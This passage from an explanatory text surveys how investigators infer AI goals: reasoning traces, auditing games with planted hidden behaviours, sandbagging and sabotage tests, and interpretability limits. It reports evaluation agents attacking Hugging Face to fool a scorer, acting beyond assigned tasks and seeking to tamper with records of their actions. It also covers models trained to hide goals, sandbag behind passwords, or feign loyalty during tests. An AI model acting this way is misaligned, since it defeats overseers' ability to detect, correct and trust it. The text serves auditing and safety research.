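Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is also an output, and a model could in principle write one thing and do another. But the text often influences the decision, as it did in the grid-world experiments described earlier, whereas an answer given in an interview afterwards cannot. If a model needs many written steps to work out a plan, the plan will also be hard to keep out of those steps.

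An incident in July 2026 shows what such text can add. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside investigators read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, which evaluates AI systems.

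METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Another plausible motive was to steal the answers to the evaluation. But many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and had a way to produce the required answer. They thought the scorer would fail them for getting it improperly. Already having a way to get the answer comes close to the guarantee in Ward and colleagues' test of intention. These agents still went on with the attack, so getting the answers was not a sufficient reason for it.

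The agents' written reasoning revealed a false belief about the scorer, which OpenAI had not set up to check how agents got their answers. An observer who saw only the agents' actions, and assumed they knew the scorer made no such check, would have seen no point in studying it and might have inferred another motive, such as hostility to Hugging Face.

More worryingly, at least 20% of the agents in the data expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, which looks like an attempt to escape human oversight. Their written reasoning also helped explain why. In the cases METR saw, the reason they gave was always to trick the automated scorer. They seemed uninterested in altering the reasoning itself, although anyone who read it would have found them out. This makes the reasoning more credible, because an agent has less reason to mislead a reader it doesn't expect.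 But this evidence would miss any motive that an agent never wrote down.

The agents also had more than one reason to take part. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but wrote that it would be useful to the group, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. As with Alice's donation to charity, a single decision may only be explained by several of these reasons together.

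The investigators could not read all the text themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and METR could not rule out that the assistants had misled the investigators on purpose. The investigators had no access to the model behind the other 95% of the agents, so they could not tell fresh copies of it exactly how the scorer works and see whether those copies still attacked, which is the test that would have separated the motives most clearly.

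## How often do investigators find goals that were planted on purpose?

Nobody can check METR's account of the agents' goals in the Hugging Face attack, because nobody knows what those goals were. To find out how often such inferences succeed, researchers run auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, secret or habit, and usually to deny it. Investigators who don't know what the team planted then try to find it.

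The investigators' access to the model depends on the rules of the game. With black-box access, they can only send the model text and read its replies. With white-box access, they can also read and change its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In some games, they can also train the model further.

In an early game, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained the model to conceal it. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This result covers only one model, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of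 probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### Secrets that a model will not state

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of secret. One model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never the word itself. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but doesn't reveal its content. The third answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. All three did well on tasks that required the secret, so they had learnt it. A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret from a single exchange.

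The most effective methods needed only black-box access. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. A related method has the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. White-box methods also helped with these two secrets, but less. One of them, the logit lens, shows which words the model would produce if its computation stopped part-way. Another uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret.

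Almost every method failed when the auditor asked for the secret word directly. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and prefilling worked notably better when the auditor used it to ask for the word in another language. White-box methods had a different problem because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case the secret may not be present in its activations.

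The auditor also had help that an investigator of a real system would lack. The kind of secret was known in advance, and for gender there were only two candidates, so a random guess would have been right half the time. In an earlier draft, white-box methods also looked unrealistically good at finding the word, because Cywiński and colleagues had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training data for the word and gender models. Without those conversations, the models' activations became biased towards the secret.

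### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench is a much larger collection. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how the researchers planted it and trained the model to hide it.

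The investigator is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to the model, with or without an extra tool, and then lists ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess describes the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
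| Writing the user's messages, with prompts written by a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Without a second model to write varied prompts, these tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. Trying to make models more honest did harm because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

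Models that had learnt a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to investigate than models that had learnt it from example conversations. Models hid the behaviour better when training penalised confessions as well as rewarding discreet answers. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination (documents, no penalty) and 22.2% for the hardest (conversations, with the penalty). White-box tools raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on those trained with the penalty.

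In some failures, the agent had relevant evidence but didn't draw the right inference from it. One model becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Another model cheats on impossible coding problems. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming contests in that model, but the agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

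Other failures may have happened because there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. Only 7 passed. The paper's detection method worked on all 7, but this doesn't show whether it can detect behaviours that appear rarely, and a dangerous hidden goal might be one of those.

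### False alarms

An AuditBench run can succeed with one right guess and nine wrong ones. Every model in the collection also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Measuring that requires including some models without planted behaviours.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find models that sandbag, meaning that they hide a capability by doing badly on purpose. A red team made two models that underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also made three benign models with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to provoke false alarms. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers, using transcripts, prompts and classifiers trained to detect deception in activations.

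The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three benign models as sandbagging. Only 25% of the models it flagged were sandbagging, while a model picked at random would have been a sandbagger 40% of the time.

The red team's best defence was to train a sandbagger to imitate the outputs of a genuinely weaker model. If the imitation is perfect, anyone without the password can't tell the two apart from their outputs. The blue team did better in a second round, when it could also train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, and the team found the sandbagger it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

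An investigator did much better in an Anthropic game in January 2026. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and included two benign ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model in invented situations. A researcher who normally does such audits read the reports and some of the transcripts, and classified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

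These saboteurs were easier to identify because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide from an audit. Even so, the automated auditor alone identified only one of the three. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report and average scores did not, because the benign models also misbehaved in various ways and a few damning transcripts barely changed the average. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

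One of those transcripts shows how little an action can reveal about intent. An employee who lacked the authority ordered a saboteur to release another AI model to the outside world. The saboteur refused, as a loyal system would. But in its written reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might build trust if the situation was a test.

### Do internals remove the ambiguity?

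Access to a model's internals doesn't always help an investigator in practice, but it might remove the ambiguity in principle. If so, a complete description of a network should support only one explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list the possible explanations.

One network computed XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network can do this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. These methods always give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps.

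Méloux and colleagues searched a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right outputs when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits. Each could be read as an average of about 536 different arrangements of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for its steps in the network. Under their causal test, a group of neurons counts as carrying out a step if overwriting those neurons always changes the output just as changing the step would. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different places. Larger networks had more explanations, and none of the networks had only one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but not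 to one.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, they studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to". They found two parts of the network that, when run alone, each ranked the right name above the other every time. One part had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96. This shows that either part can do the task, but not that the whole network does it in both ways.

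Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, instead changed a few neurons and left the rest of the network running. Three small models answered questions such as who the villain is in the film whose hero is Simba. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question made the models prefer the wrong answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, either of two sets that shared no neurons could do this alone. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident of its answer, though Yavuz calls that finding exploratory.

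Circuits that look different may implement the same mechanism, in which case the ambiguity between them is harmless. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The same tests detected the difference in control models that used two different rules. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran a functional test on its own set of alternative circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. Investigators therefore have to check case by case whether the ambiguity is harmless.

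Another reply is to make the methods more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that rephrasing the prompts can change the circuit a method finds, and offers guarantees against this. A method with such a guarantee will find the same circuit when the prompts are rephrased, but another method could still find a different one.

A more general problem is that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this under reasonable assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A flexible enough translation can carry out the algorithm's steps itself, much as an unrestricted planner lets any reward fit any behaviour in Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

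A similar remedy is to restrict what counts as a translation. Most researchers allow only linear ones, in which each variable corresponds to a direction among the activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this restriction, reporting no known case of a pretrained language model that stores such a variable non-linearly. But it also describes small networks that clearly do, so the restriction is an assumption about how a model stores information and could be false for a particular model.

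Anyone who has the whole network can run it on any input to see what it would do there. But nobody can run every input, so people need simplified accounts of the network, such as a description of its goal, and these can be ambiguous. Two accounts that agree on all the inputs tried so far may predict different behaviour on others, as "red" and "left" do for the box robot. If they agree on every possible input, the difference between them is like that between two reward functions that differ only in their units.

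Access to the robot's internals does make new tests possible. Suppose investigators find one signal that seems to stand for colour and another that seems to stand for side. They could swap the colour signals of the two boxes and leave the side signals alone. This would separate red from left, as repainting the boxes would, but without leaving a smell of paint.

They may have labelled the signals wrongly. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and its preference for the right answer fell by 27%, so the answer depended on those neurons. But giving them the values they had during other questions about capitals changed almost nothing, so there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question. The first result alone could have led an investigator to conclude that the neurons stored facts about capitals.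 A supposed colour signal could likewise be something the robot needs for every choice.

### From planted goals to real ones

A goal that arises by accident in training may be harder to find than a planted one, or easier. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models were given narrow extra training, which alters a small and readable part of a network, while a natural goal may be spread more widely through it. A natural goal might be easier to find if the system reasons about it in writing. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models wrote no reasoning about it, but a system that had to work out when to sandbag might do so. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

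The comparison between black-box and white-box tools may not carry over either. *Pando* (2026) observes that investigators in these games can often get the hidden information by asking the model enough questions, so it is hard to tell what examining its internals adds. If a system never revealed its goal in text, its internals might be the only evidence.

Investigators in a game also know that a planted goal is likely, and the chance that a flagged model has a hidden goal depends on how common such goals are. Suppose an audit catches 60% of models with a hidden goal and wrongly flags 20% of the others. In a game where half the models have a hidden goal, a flagged model has a 75% chance of having one. If only one real model in a hundred has a hidden goal, the chance for a flagged model is about 3%. A clean result lowers a real model's chance of having a hidden goal from 1% to 0.5%, so passing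 this audit adds little reassurance.

The numbers of models are also small. An audit that catches each saboteur with a probability of only 37% would still catch three out of three one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, if an audit raises no false alarms on two benign models, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 78%.

Testing more models would narrow these margins, but an average would still not bound the worst case. Using ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified the model that defers to mistaken users in only 17. Its average of 35.5% does not reflect its success rate on either model. Real hidden goals are also not drawn at random from the researchers' list of 14. Training that penalises signs of misbehaviour could remove the goals that are easy to find and leave the others. On the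 AuditBench models that were hardest to investigate, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.
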